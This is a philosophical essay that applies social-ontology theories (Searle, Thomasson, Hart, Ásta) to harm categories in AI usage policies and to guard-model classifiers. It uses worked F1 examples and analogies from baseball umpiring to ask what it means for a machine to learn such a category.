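# Harm categories in AI usage policies as social and institutional kinds

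## What a harm category is and what it means for a machine to learn one

Companies that offer AI systems publish rules that sort forbidden uses into categories such as harassment, self-harm, hate speech, weapons and fraud. Governments write similar lists. These categories define what users may not ask for, and they supply the labels for software that checks requests and answers for violations. It is not obvious what a machine is learning to recognise when it learns to recognise hate speech. A post violates a hate speech rule only because somebody wrote the rule, whereas gold would be gold even if nobody had named it. Money, marriage and citizenship depend on people in a similar way. Philosophers who work on social ontology, the study of what the social world consists of, have developed several accounts of them that can also be applied to harm categories.

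### Policies, categories and guard models

A *usage policy* is a document that states which uses or content a developer or platform prohibits. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026 according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, applies to everyone who submits input to the company's products, including people who chat with its Claude models and businesses that build software on them. A user who breaks the rules risks a warning, restricted service or loss of access. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, carry similar penalties and let users appeal.

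A *harm category* is a named class of prohibited or restricted content or conduct in a usage policy, law or safety standard. Some categories are listed without definitions. OpenAI's usage policy forbids "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" without defining any of the four. Other categories are defined. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), which describes safety software from the Chinese company Alibaba, defines "Suicide & Self-Harm" as content "advocating, directly encouraging, or detailing methods for" suicide, self-harm and other activities that could seriously injure or kill. Its definition of "Politically Sensitive Topics" covers only deliberate and demonstrable falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures that could deceive or harm the public. An accurate account of a sensitive event falls outside that definition, though a reader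 who saw only the name would probably include it.

Government standards can be just as brief. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) lists 31 types of risk, mostly as bare phrases such as "discrimination on the basis of regional origin", and leaves each provider to work out its own criteria for telling them apart.

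A *guard model* classifies prompts or outputs by whether they violate a safety policy. It runs alongside the model that converses with the user. In the simplest arrangement, which *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) sets out formally, the guard labels each request either "safe" or as one of a fixed number of named risks. The main model answers the safe requests, and the system returns a standard refusal to the rest. Guards like those described in *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, can also check the answers. Companies seldom rely on one guard alone. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers and reasoning models alongside blocklists and human review.

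A guard's output is a judgment about whether a violation occurred, and it can be wrong. Anthropic tells its users that being blocked "does not by itself indicate a violation" of the policy.

To build a guard, developers collect examples, label them, adjust the model until its outputs match the labels, and then test it on examples they held back. The Qwen team trained theirs on more than 1.19 million samples. They used votes from other Qwen models to label the samples that had no labels, and checked the votes against a small set labelled by people. In this setting, a machine has "learned" a category when it can predict the right labels for new cases, whether or not it understands why anyone objects to the content.

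The Chinese standard defines a classification model as one that outputs the categories "to which the input belongs". This wording presupposes that a post belongs to a category before any model or moderator has looked at it, so a label is right if it matches that category. The presupposition is plainly true for some categories but disputed for harm categories.

### Categories and kinds

A category is an entry in a document or a concept in someone's head, and a kind is what the category may pick out in the world. Anyone can make a category by writing one down. It is easy to check what belongs in "things Maria owns that weigh less than a kilo", for example, but studying Maria's spoon would reveal nothing about her umbrella. So even if a policy lists "hate speech" and people can apply the phrase, that does not establish that it picks out a kind.

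A *natural kind* is a kind whose members share causally linked properties, so that findings about some members extend to others. Gold is the standard example. Every gold atom has 79 protons, the protons fix the number of electrons, and the electrons' arrangement accounts for the metal's colour, conductivity and resistance to rust. A chemist who finds that one pure sample melts at about 1,064 °C can therefore expect other pure samples to melt at the same temperature. Some philosophers also require an essence that all members have and nothing else has. The minimal account requires only the causal links, so it can include diseases and biological species, whose members vary a good deal.

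A *social kind* exists only because people think and act in certain ways. Money and recessions are both social kinds. A banknote, for example, buys bread because shopkeepers accept it. An *institutional kind*, such as permanent resident, is a social kind that explicit rules create and that someone with authority applies. Permanent residents share a status that an official granted, and whatever the law attaches to it, even though they may have no language, trade or birthplace in common.

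Social kinds seem to differ from gold in where the links between their properties come from. A statute connects the residence permit with the right to work, and a legislature could disconnect them next year, but it couldn't change gold's melting point. As long as the statute is in force, an employer who learns that an applicant is a permanent resident can still infer quite a lot. Some regularities also go beyond what the law specifies. In many countries, for example, married men live longer than unmarried men. Many philosophers therefore allow that a social kind might also meet the minimal conditions for a natural kind.

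Harm categories look most like institutional kinds. Companies write them, staff and software apply them, and consequences follow. If a post violates a policy, one can infer that its author may lose their account. It is much less clear whether violating posts share anything else, in their wording or their effects on readers, that would let a machine generalize from labelled cases to new ones.

### Measuring success

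Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 posts, of which 50 violate the policy. It flags 60 posts, and 40 of those 60 are violations. Its *precision*, the share of flagged items that are violations, is 40/60, or about 0.67. Its *recall*, the share of violations that it flagged, is 40/50, or 0.80. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

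F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays near the lower of the two numbers. A classifier that flagged all 1,000 posts would have perfect recall, a precision of 0.05 and an F1 of about 0.10. Accuracy is a poor guide when violations are rare, because a classifier that flagged nothing would classify 950 of the 1,000 posts correctly and catch no violations. Developers of guard models commonly report F1. The South Korean company Kakao, for instance, used it to compare its guard with foreign ones on Korean text.

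F1 measures agreement with labels that someone has already assigned. Suppose a second company has a narrower policy and counts only 10 of the same 1,000 posts as violations, all of them among the 60 the classifier flagged. The classifier's output is the same, but recall is now perfect, precision drops to 10/60, and F1 falls to about 0.29.

### One post under two policies

Suppose someone writes on a public forum, "People from Eastwick are lazy and can't drive." Eastwick is an invented town. The post insults people for where they come from, but the insult is mild and threatens nobody.

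Suppose one policy prohibits hate speech, which it defines to include insults as well as threats against people because of their race, religion, place of origin and similar traits, while another prohibits only threats of violence. The same Eastwick post violates the first policy and complies with the second.

Both policies are simplified, but similar ones exist. Kakao's *Operation Policy*, which governs the messaging service KakaoTalk, lists "Place of Origin (country, region, etc.)" among the traits it protects. The Eastwick case would be less clear under it than under the invented policy, because Kakao defines hate speech as "extreme verbal violence", which the post is not, but also forbids users to promote prejudice over a person's origin, which the post arguably does. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), from the company behind the chatbot Grok, is near the narrow end. It has no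 hate speech entry, and its closest specific prohibition is on "critically harming or promoting critically harming human life", although it also bars defamation and, in general terms, abusive activity. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, falls between the two. It covers insults about character and protects national origin but does not list towns, so the Eastwick post would probably be allowed unless moderators took "Eastwick" as a stand-in for a protected group.

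### Three senses of a stable target

Whether the label on the Eastwick post is a stable target for a machine to learn depends on what one holds constant. Here *x* is the post and *y* is its label, which is 1 for a violation and 0 for none.

Start with a single policy that never changes. The label then depends on the post alone:

y = g(x)

Under the broad policy, g(Eastwick post) = 1. Many guard models are trained to approximate a function like g. Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a report on another guard model, describes the usual method as one in which risk definitions are "absorbed into model parameters". The developer picks a policy and labels the data by it, and the trained model no longer needs the policy's text.

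This works only if all the labels come from the same policy. If 70 per cent of the labels on posts like the Eastwick one come from moderators who apply the broad policy and 30 per cent from moderators who apply the narrow one, a classifier that sees only the posts does best by answering "violation" every time. Its answers will still fail to match 30 per cent of the labels, however capable it is. The Alibaba team had a similar problem when it merged public datasets, each with its own implicit standard. When the team relabelled everything by one scheme, some samples flipped from safe to unsafe or the reverse. It discarded some of these, about 10 per cent of the data, to get "a more stable learning target". Language models did the relabelling, so an unknown part of that 10 per cent may be error rather than a difference of standards.

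The test scores in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* support the same conclusion. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content on which policies might differ. The guard counts such content as unsafe in its strict setting and as safe in its loose setting. On the Aegis test set, the largest version scored an F1 of 91.4 (out of 100) in the strict setting and 76.0 in the loose one. On another set, OpenAIModeration, it scored higher in the loose setting (81.3) than in the strict one (68.8). Apparently the people who labelled the two sets drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places. But the sets also contain different texts, so the scores cannot show how much of the reversal is due to policy.

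One way to deal with conflicting labels is to make the policy, *p*, part of the input:

y = f(p, x)

Now f(broad, Eastwick post) = 1 and f(narrow, Eastwick post) = 0, and the two labels no longer contradict each other. The earlier function g is f with one policy filled in. Some recent guards, known as policy-conditioned classifiers, receive the policy text along with the content. Their target is stable if policies apply to posts regularly enough that a machine trained on some policies could apply a new one. This is a stronger condition than stability under a single policy. A classifier could learn which posts the broad policy prohibits without being able to apply the narrow one.

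Writing the label as f(p, x) also assumes that the policy and the post together determine it, because a function returns exactly one output for each input. With real policies, this does not always seem to be true. Kakao considers the "overall context" of a statement, and OpenAI may grant particular partners exceptions to some of its restrictions. In principle, *x* can include the context and the user's identity, but discretion is harder to handle this way. Where a speaker's intention is unclear, Meta states only that it "may remove" the content. Two moderators with the same post and the same information could both follow that sentence and reach opposite decisions.

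Finally, policies change. With *t* for the date, the label becomes:

y_t = f(p_t, x)

If the forum replaces its broad policy with the narrow one in March, the Eastwick post violates the rules in February but is allowed in April. Companies routinely revise their policies. OpenAI's changelog has 14 entries since February 2021. The earliest concerns a ban on "Tweet and Instagram generators", a category the current policy doesn't list separately. An archived page from Meta lists at least 25 dated versions of its hate speech rules between May 2018 and February 2024. One earlier version gave "I don't like", said of a protected group, as an example of prohibited dismissal. Meta has since removed that example.

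Counting policy versions exaggerates how unstable the labels are, because most revisions leave most labels unchanged. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) mentions model training, young users, high-stakes uses, national security and companies that resell access, but not insults or harassment. When a revision changes the relevant rule, a classifier that learned g is out of date, while one that learned f can apply the new rule if someone supplies its text. Neither can predict from the posts what the platform will prohibit next year.

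The question of what it means for a machine to learn a harm category can be split into three. Given one fixed policy, is there a function g for a classifier to learn, or only a series of decisions for it to imitate? If there is such a function, does some f extend it to policies that nobody has written yet? When labels change over time, how much of the change comes from new wording, which an operator can give the classifier, and how much from people reading the same wording differently?

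The answers depend partly on what makes the Eastwick post a violation. If it is a violation because it meets the condition in a rule the community accepts, a guard that flags it can be right even when the moderator allows it. If the moderator's decision is what makes it a violation, the guard was predicting that decision and got it wrong. And if the category ought to serve some purpose, such as protecting people from exclusion, the guard and the moderator could agree and both be mistaken.

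## The collective acceptance account: rules that make content prohibited

The best-known theory of how a rule can make something a violation comes from the American philosopher John Searle. He argued that communities create statuses such as "money" and "president" by accepting rules about what counts as money or who counts as president. He presented the theory in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) and revised it in *Making the Social World* (2010). His examples are banknotes, marriages and touchdowns, but the theory applies to content policies with few changes.

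### How a rule creates a status

Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, tells a parable about a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. The wall decays until only a line of stones remains, yet people go on treating the line as a boundary they may not cross. The wall physically kept people out, but the stones do so only because the community accepts that they mark a boundary. Searle calls this a *status function*, which a thing can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status.

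When a community regularly assigns a status, it follows a *constitutive rule*, which has the form "X counts as Y in context C". Bills that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issues (X) count as money (Y) in the United States (C). Searle contrasts constitutive rules with *regulative rules*, such as the rule to drive on the right, which govern something people could do anyway. The rules of chess are constitutive because nobody could play chess without them.

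Constitutive rules can be stacked. Making certain noises counts as uttering an English sentence, uttering that sentence counts as making a promise, and making that promise can count as entering a contract.

A status brings what Searle calls *deontic powers*, such as rights, duties and permissions. A landowner has authority over the land and must pay the taxes on it. Some statuses bring only burdens. A driver with a parking ticket owes the fine whether or not she wants to pay it. Searle thinks that such reasons to act, which don't depend on what anyone wants, hold human societies together.

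### Filling in the formula for a harm category

For the broad policy that prohibits the Eastwick post, the formula reads as follows:

- X is a post that insults or threatens people because of their race, religion, place of origin or a similar trait.
- Y is prohibited hate speech.
- C is this forum, for as long as the policy is in force.

The powers belong to people, because a post can't have duties. Users have a duty not to publish such posts. The operator may remove them and, if its terms allow it, suspend the user's account. The user may have a right to appeal. On an AI service, the operator may also refuse requests for such content.

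Here too, the classifications stack. The words "lazy and can't drive" count as an insult among English speakers, an insult over someone's place of origin counts as hate speech on the forum, and repeated hate speech may count as grounds for suspension. The company controls only the upper levels. It didn't decide what English speakers take as an insult and can't change that by revising its policy.

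Searle says that being a drunk is not normally an institutional fact, because no recognised rights or duties go with it. It becomes one if the law sets criteria for being a certified drunk and attaches penalties. The word "hateful" is similar. People called remarks hateful long before any company had a policy, but a remark becomes *prohibited hate speech* only where a policy sets criteria and consequences. The everyday word and the policy's term may then cover different posts, even if they are spelled the same.

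Frank Hindriks, in *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World*, argues that the distinction between regulative and constitutive rules is mainly linguistic. Regulative rules, he says, mention deontic powers explicitly, while constitutive rules leave them implicit. If he is right, "do not post origin-based insults" and "origin-based insults count as prohibited" are two wordings of much the same rule. That would answer the objection that a prohibition looks regulative because it doesn't create the activity it bans, as people insulted each other's home towns before there were forums.

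Killmister's *A Metaphysics of Dehumanization* (2024) draws a tidier division between rules for what qualifies as a member of a kind and rules for what powers its members have. A usage policy contains both, and the name of the category connects them. Suppose a policy has four qualifying conditions and three consequences. Linking each condition directly to each consequence would take twelve rules. Using the name "hate speech" takes only seven, four for what counts as hate speech and three for what follows from it. The Danish jurist Alf Ross made this point about the word "ownership" in 1957. A category name may therefore be only a drafting convenience, and the posts it covers may have nothing in common except how the operator may treat them.

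### Dependent on minds, yet true or false

On Searle's theory, a violation can depend on people's acceptance of a rule without being a matter of opinion, because he separates two senses of "subjective". A pain is subjective in the *ontological* sense, because it exists only if somebody feels it. The statement that Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens is subjective in the *epistemic* sense, because its truth depends on people's attitudes, whereas the statement that Rembrandt was born in 1606 is epistemically objective. Money's existence depends on minds, but somebody who thinks that a genuine twenty-dollar bill isn't money is mistaken. Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, goes further and denies that dependence on minds makes social kinds subjective even in the ontological sense.

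By the same reasoning, a moderator who says that the Eastwick post complies with the broad policy has made a mistake. But Searle's argument shows only that dependence on minds doesn't *rule out* objectivity. Whether a particular status is objective also depends on the X term. Whether the Bureau issued a bill is a matter of record. If a policy made posts in bad taste count as prohibited, that would be a valid constitutive rule and the company could enforce it, but whether a given post was in bad taste would be as much a matter of opinion as the merits of Rubens. "Insult" probably falls between the two.

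### Whose acceptance counts

Collective acceptance is an odd description of how usage policies come about, because a developer writes the policy alone and few users read it.

Searle's 2010 revision seems to help. In it, he holds that people create all institutional facts through *status function declarations*, representations that make something the case by representing it as the case. His example in *Human Social Reality and Language* is the statement on American banknotes that they are legal tender. The officials who put it there make the notes legal tender by saying so, rather than reporting an existing fact or giving an order. A company that publishes "we prohibit hate speech" could be doing the same kind of thing.

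However, a declaration works only if people recognise the speaker's standing to make it. A tourist in the public gallery can't adjourn parliament. Gouvea, in *Departing from Searle in the Metaphysics of Institutions*, argues that the declaration account isn't independent of the older recognition account, so the question of whose recognition counts remains.

A better reply is that users accept a more general rule, that whatever the operator publishes as its policy counts as the rules of the service. The hate speech rule gets its standing from this general rule, so users don't need to accept it separately. They can recognise the operator's authority and still dislike its decisions, and in the 2010 book Searle counts even grudging acknowledgement as acceptance. A driver who contests her ticket through the official procedure treats the officials as entitled to decide, even if she thinks the speed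 limit is absurd. Users who appeal against a suspension do something similar.

Gouvea's example of a reading group suggests when ticking "I agree" amounts to acceptance. The group's members agree to meet on Fridays to discuss Aristotle's *Eudemian Ethics*. Someone who joins without knowing what the book is about still helps to constitute the group, but a one-year-old who says yes does not, nor does an adult who thinks the title refers to something other than a text. By this standard, a user who ticks the box without reading the rules has accepted them as long as she understands that they are rules and that the company sets them, while a small child who taps the box to make it go away has not. The group also doesn't have to be unanimous or well informed. Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, allows that a group may accept a principle that some members don't, and that people may sustain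 a king's status while believing that God established it.

In *Searle's Theory of Social Reality and Some Social Reality*, Han objects that Searle's theory fits democracies but can't explain how dictatorships maintain institutional facts for long periods without collective acceptance. Searle holds that totalitarian leaders are desperately insecure because their power, too, lasts only while people accept it. This answers only part of the objection. A dictator's fear of revolt shows that the regime would fall if enough people stopped obeying, but people may obey only because they know the police are armed, without accepting the regime's authority.

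Users can leave a platform more easily than subjects can leave a dictatorship, but an operator depends less on acceptance than a government does, because software enforces many of its rules. A guard that blocks a request is like the wall in Searle's parable, which stops people whether or not they recognise it as a boundary. The written rule is like the line of stones, which works only if people recognise it. Acceptance adds a distinction between blocks that the operator was entitled to impose and blocks that were mistakes.

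### One text, two statuses

Searle's formula combines a rule with the thing it applies to. Brian Epstein, whose model Gouvea ranks among the most promising recent ones in the field, separates them. He distinguishes *anchors*, the facts that set up a rule, from *grounds*, the facts that satisfy its conditions. For example, a particular note is money because the Bureau issued it, and that fact is a ground. It matters that the Bureau issued the note because Americans accept a rule that notes issued by the Bureau are money, and their acceptance is an anchor.

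The Eastwick post has the same wording and mocks the same people on both forums, but the anchors differ. One company published a broad policy and the other a narrow one, and each has its own users who recognise its authority. The post can therefore have a different status on each forum without contradiction, just as a banknote can be legal tender on one side of a border and not on the other. If two moderators at the same company label the post differently, they do contradict each other, and one of them is wrong if the rule settles the case.

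In the notation y = f(p, x), anchors determine which policy p is in force, and grounds are the features of x that determine the label once p is fixed. A classifier given only the post has information about the grounds but not the anchors, so it cannot reliably predict labels that come from a mixture of policies.

The distinction also explains how new labels can apply to old posts. When a developer relabels posts from 2015 under this year's scheme, the grounds come from 2015 and the anchors from this year. The new labels can all be correct even if nobody broke a rule by posting at the time. Checking whether anyone did would require the policy in force in 2015.

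### What the makers of a rule cannot get wrong

Everyone could be wrong about what makes something gold, and for most of history people were. Thomasson argues that a community can't be wrong in the same way about its own institutional kinds. Her argument starts from a principle about what it takes to belong to such a kind, K. In slightly simplified form:

x is K if and only if there is a set of conditions M such that

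1. the community accepts that anything meeting M is K, and
2. x meets M.

Suppose a forum's community accepts that any post meeting M is prohibited hate speech. A post that meets M then satisfies both clauses, so it is prohibited hate speech. The community can't later discover that M was insufficient, because its acceptance makes M sufficient, whereas a chemist's acceptance of a theory about a metal doesn't change the metal. The whole community also can't be ignorant of the kind. Gold existed before anyone knew what it was, but no post could be prohibited hate speech on a forum where nobody accepted any rule about what qualified.

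Thomasson limits this privilege to conditions that the community accepts as sufficient, which excludes conditions it only believes to be necessary. For example, a forum's staff might believe that a post must name a protected group to count as hate speech, but they would be wrong if they had also accepted a rule that covers coded stand-ins for such groups. They could also be wrong about whether the rule reduces harm, or about who breaks it. The privilege belongs to the community collectively, so outsiders have to investigate what the kind is and can get it wrong, much as anyone can with gold.

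The privilege doesn't extend to individual posts either, since a moderator can know the rule and still misread a post. Thomasson distinguishes statuses that a community creates wholesale from those it creates one at a time. A bill that meets the accepted conditions is money even if nobody has looked at it, whereas a president has to be sworn in. On the collective acceptance account, violations are created wholesale. The Eastwick post violates the broad policy from the moment it goes up, even if nobody ever reports it. Suspensions are created one at a time, since an account stays active until a staff member or the company's software suspends it.

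A guard model lacks the makers' privilege. It has to infer the category from labelled examples or the policy's text, much as an anthropologist infers what a foreign society uses as money, and it can be wrong. But if violations are wholesale, every case the rule settles has a correct label before anyone reviews the post, and both the guard and the moderator can get that label wrong. The function g is therefore well defined, at least for those cases, but it may still be hard to learn. A community could accept a list of conditions as arbitrary as "things Maria owns that weigh less than a kilo", and every item would then have a correct label with no useful pattern behind the labels.

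### Where the rule runs out

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that no rule stated in general words settles every case. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of rules *open texture*. He argued that it arises because rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they would want in the cases they didn't foresee.

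A post might say that players from a certain server in an online game are lazy and can't drive. The server might be a "place of origin" for people who met there and call it home. The broad policy was written without this case in mind, and its definition leaves open whether a server counts.

Vagueness is a slightly different problem, because it can arise even in cases that everybody foresaw. "Can't drive" can be weakened to "drive badly", then to "drive a bit slowly", then to "drive carefully". The last version insults nobody, but it is hard to believe that the insult disappears at an exact point. Brännmark argues in *Three sources of social indeterminacy* that indeterminacy is pervasive in social life and that social ontologists have neglected it. Searle's own account suggests why indeterminacy would be pervasive. He holds that an institutional fact consists of brute facts plus a representation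 of them, in language or something like it, as having a status. If the words are vague, nothing further makes the status precise.

Chemists who disagree about whether a sample is gold can analyse it and discover a boundary that nobody drew. Harm categories differ from gold in this respect. Franda, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argues from the vagueness of social kinds that they have no natural boundaries independent of our thought. A learner that studied a million more borderline posts might learn a lot about how moderators react to them, but it wouldn't discover a line that was already in the rule.

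Thomasson's principle settles some cases that look hard. If a post clearly meets none of the accepted conditions, it isn't a violation, however unpleasant it is, so whatever a policy clearly doesn't cover is permitted. But when it is indeterminate whether a post meets a condition, it is also indeterminate whether the post is a violation. Catch-all clauses, such as SpaceXSI's general ban on abusive activity, leave fewer posts clearly permitted and more in doubt.

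Exceptions cause further difficulty. Hart pointed out in an earlier paper that legal concepts are *defeasible*: a signed contract may fail if one party signed under duress, and courts also look to precedent. Thomasson answers that the accepted condition can include all this. Something is a contract if it meets certain requirements and is similar enough to earlier cases that judges counted as contracts, *unless* certain circumstances hold. Her argument still holds, but the guarantee becomes less informative. A forum can't be wrong that posts similar enough to past violations are violations, but a moderator or a machine can't determine from this whether the game-server post is similar enough.

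For a learner, this means that f(p, x) is a *partial* function, one that returns no value for some inputs. Companies usually need a label anyway, so somebody supplies one. Suppose the rule settles 900 of 1,000 posts, and moderators split evenly on the other 100. A guard that labels all 900 settled posts correctly will match one moderator's labels on half of the rest, on average, and so score 950 out of 1,000. Reading the policy better could not raise that score. The guard might score higher by learning the moderator's habits, but those are not part of the rule.

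Habits can become rules, though. Killmister observes that the conditions for belonging to a social kind change more often through what people treat as a member than through explicit amendment. If shops everywhere refused one-dollar bills, those bills would stop working as money, but the rest of the currency would not. Likewise, if moderators consistently remove insults about game servers and users come to expect it, the community may come to accept an unwritten condition. Labels on such posts would then have changed and become settled while the policy's text stayed the same, so a policy-conditioned classifier that received only the text would miss the change.

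Hart holds that until a practice of that kind forms, an official who decides an open case exercises discretion and in effect makes a little new law. On this view, a moderator who decides such a case gives the post a status it didn't already have. The philosopher Ásta models social categories in general on such decisions, holding that people belong to a category because others confer membership on them.

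## The conferral account: decisions that make content a violation

Ásta sets out this theory in *Categories We Live By* (2018), which is mostly about categories such as gender, race and disability, but she introduces it with the example of a baseball umpire. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire judges whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an area over home plate that runs roughly from the batter's knees to the chest. If he thinks it did, he calls a strike, and three strikes put the batter out. On Ásta's account, his call makes the pitch a strike even if he is wrong about the ball's path.

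### Ásta's schema

Ásta describes each status with the same five entries. She fills them in differently for *institutional* statuses, which somebody grants under explicit rules, and *communal* statuses, which people give each other informally.

| | Institutional status | Communal status |
|---|---|---|
| Conferred property | the status | the status |
| Who | a person, entity or group in authority | a person, entity or group with standing |
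| What | an explicit speech act or other public act | attitudes and behaviour, explicit or implicit |
| When | in the appropriate circumstances, such as a particular place or in front of witnesses | in a particular context |
| Base property | the feature the authorities are trying to track | the feature the others are trying to track, consciously or not |

In both cases, a person can get the status without having the base property, as long as the others take her to have it.

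A California driving licence is an institutional status. An official of the Department of Motor Vehicles grants it after judging that the applicant meets the requirements, and the applicant gets it even if that judgment is wrong. Popularity at school is a communal status. Pupils whose opinion counts treat someone as popular, without any official granting the status, and she can then sit where she likes at lunch. Institutional statuses bring deontic powers, while communal ones bring influence or restrictions that no rule provides for. Ásta holds that having a status simply is having these "constraints and enablements".

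A forum has both sorts. Regular members may treat a newcomer as a troll and ignore everything he writes, but only the operator's staff or software can make him a suspended user.

### Undetected strikes and unreported posts

Ásta uses the umpire to argue against Searle. On Searle's formula, a pitch with the right path counts as a strike whatever the umpire calls, so the umpire's only job is to detect whether it was one. Some strikes would then go undetected and have no effect on the game. As Drummond puts the argument in *Pitches and Paintings* (2023), it is odd to hold that such a pitch *counts* as a strike when it never actually counted.

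The two theories disagree about the status of the Eastwick post before anyone reviews it. On the collective acceptance account, the post violates the broad policy as soon as it goes up, whereas on the conferral account it becomes a violation when a moderator decides that it is one.

Ásta's argument is weaker for posts than for pitches. An umpire can't call a missed strike a week later, but a moderator can find a post a year later and remove it. A post that fits the rule's description of banned content already exposes its author to a penalty, even if nobody has noticed it yet.

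Baseball's rules don't clearly support either side. The legal scholar Tallarita (2026), in *Calling Balls and Strikes*, quotes the official definition of a strike as "a legal pitch when so called by the umpire" that meets one of seven conditions, such as passing through any part of the strike zone. Read literally, this requires both the call and one of the conditions. A wide pitch that the umpire calls a strike would fail the definition, though it would still bring the batter closer to being out.

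According to baseball lore, a batter once asked the umpire Bill Klem whether a pitch was a ball or a strike, and Klem answered, "Sonny, it ain't nothing 'til I call it." The literary theorist Stanley Fish took this to mean that whoever holds the power decides what is true, which is a more extreme view than Ásta's. Tallarita objects that calls can be good or bad, and that players, fans and umpires assess them by the rules, shared practices and unwritten principles of the game. Ásta can agree that a call may be bad, because she keeps the base property, which here is the ball's path. On her account, an umpire who misjudges that path and calls a strike has made a mistake, but the pitch still counts as a strike.

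Both sides therefore recognise two facts about a moderated post: whether it meets the rule's condition, and what the moderator decided. They disagree about which fact makes the post a violation.

### From people to posts

Ásta's theory concerns properties of people, so it covers "suspended user" but needs extending to cover "prohibited post". Drummond has extended it to art in a similar way. On his account, an object becomes an artwork when somebody with institutional authority, such as a curator hanging a show, judges that it repeats, amplifies or repudiates the story of earlier art. The object can then sell for much more, and critics assess it by different standards. A child's painting doesn't become art in this sense, even if the family admires it.

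The same schema fits a post under the broad policy, with either a person or a machine making the decision.

| | Human moderator | Automated classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Conferred property | being prohibited hate speech on this forum | the same |
| Who | a moderator whom the operator has authorised | the classifier, if the operator lets its output take effect |
| What | entering the decision "violation" | returning a score above the operator's threshold |
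| When | during review, while the policy is in force | when a user submits the post, while the policy is in force |
| Base property | insulting or threatening people over their race, religion, place of origin or a similar trait | the same on paper, but in practice whatever the training labels recorded |

### Whether a classifier confers or predicts

While officials review a possible foul in a football match, broadcasters often ask a referee who isn't officiating for an opinion. Drummond points out that this opinion plays no role in the game, even if it is correct. Similarly, a classifier that only sorts posts into a queue for human review predicts what the moderators will decide, or estimates what they ought to decide, but doesn't confer the status of violation on a post.

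If the operator automatically removes whatever the classifier flags, the classifier's output has the same consequences as a moderator's decision. Its authority then comes from the operator's procedures, not from how users regard the software. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) draws this distinction between a machine's perceived status and its formal authority. A user confuses the two if they treat a chatbot's remark that a post is hateful as an official ruling.

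Some arrangements fall in between. Anthropic states that a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation, which implies that its guards can stop a request without making it a violation of the policy.

Authority may not be enough for a classifier to confer a status. VanKammen and Rea, in *A Dilemma for Conferralism*, reduce Ásta's theory to three conditions. Those who confer a status must have the authority or standing to do so, aim to track a base property, and perceive the person or thing as having that property, whether or not it does. An operator can give a classifier authority, but it is doubtful that a classifier aims at anything or perceives a post as insulting. Treating the company as the one who confers and the classifier as its instrument doesn't help much, since perhaps nobody at the company has seen the post.

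The operator could instead declare in advance that any post the classifier flags counts as a violation. This is Searle's formula again, with "flagged by the classifier" as the X term. The classifier then can't be wrong about a post's status, and its F1 against its own decisions is 1.0 no matter what it flags. To find out whether the classifier works well, the operator has to compare its output with something else, such as the written rule.

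### What an appeal does

Since the start of the 2026 season, a batter, pitcher or catcher in Major League Baseball has been able to challenge a ball or strike call. An automated strike zone then judges the pitch again, and its verdict replaces the umpire's. If nobody challenges the call, it stands, however accurately a machine might have measured the pitch. The procedure, not accuracy, therefore determines whether the machine's judgment confers a status on the pitch or is only a measurement.

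On Ásta's account, the umpire was wrong about the path of the ball, but the pitch was a strike until the machine's verdict gave it a new status. When the league adopted the system, its commissioner, Rob Manfred, praised "the ability to correct a missed call" (Michigan Public, 2025), which suggests instead that the pitch was never really a strike and that the appeal revealed this.

Suppose a forum moderator flags the Eastwick post on Monday, the author loses her account, and an appeal reverses the decision on Friday. If the post was never a violation, she was entitled to her account all week, and the operator may owe her something for the lost days. If it was a violation until Friday, the suspension was valid while it lasted, though it rested on a mistake. A policy could adopt either rule by stating whether a successful appeal applies retroactively.

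Appeals also correct the record unevenly. By mid-June 2026, players had challenged 4,452 calls and the automated zone had reversed 2,373 of them, or 53.3 per cent, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026). That is higher than umpires' overall error rate because players choose which calls to challenge, and a team starts with only two challenges and loses one each time it fails. The rate also depends on who appeals. Catchers won 59.4 per cent of their challenges and batters 47.4 per cent. Likewise, if a forum updates its labels after successful appeals, it corrects mistakes about users who appeal and leaves the others in the data. It also misses most posts that moderators wrongly allowed, unless the people who reported them can appeal too.

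### Two kinds of training label

Training labels taken from past decisions record the conferred status. Labels can also come from people who compare posts with the written rule, and these labels record those people's estimates of the base property.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts meet the rule's criteria for a violation, and moderators flag 90 of these and 30 others. A model that copies the moderators' decisions perfectly would flag 120 posts, while one that applies the rule perfectly would flag 100.

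| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-copying model, scored against the rule | 90/120 = 0.75 | 90/100 = 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Rule-following model, scored against the decisions | 90/100 = 0.90 | 90/120 = 0.75 | 0.82 |

Each model is perfect by one standard and has an F1 score of 0.82 by the other. The score is the same for both because swapping the model's output with the labels only swaps precision and recall. A score of 0.82 therefore can't show whether the model is wrong, the moderators are wrong, or the two have different targets. Accuracy would hide the problem almost completely, since the rule and the decisions agree on 960 of the 1,000 posts.

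A model that followed neither standard could look better than a model that followed either one. If it flagged only the 90 posts that were violations under both the rule and the moderators' decisions, it would score 0.95 against the rule and 0.86 against the decisions.

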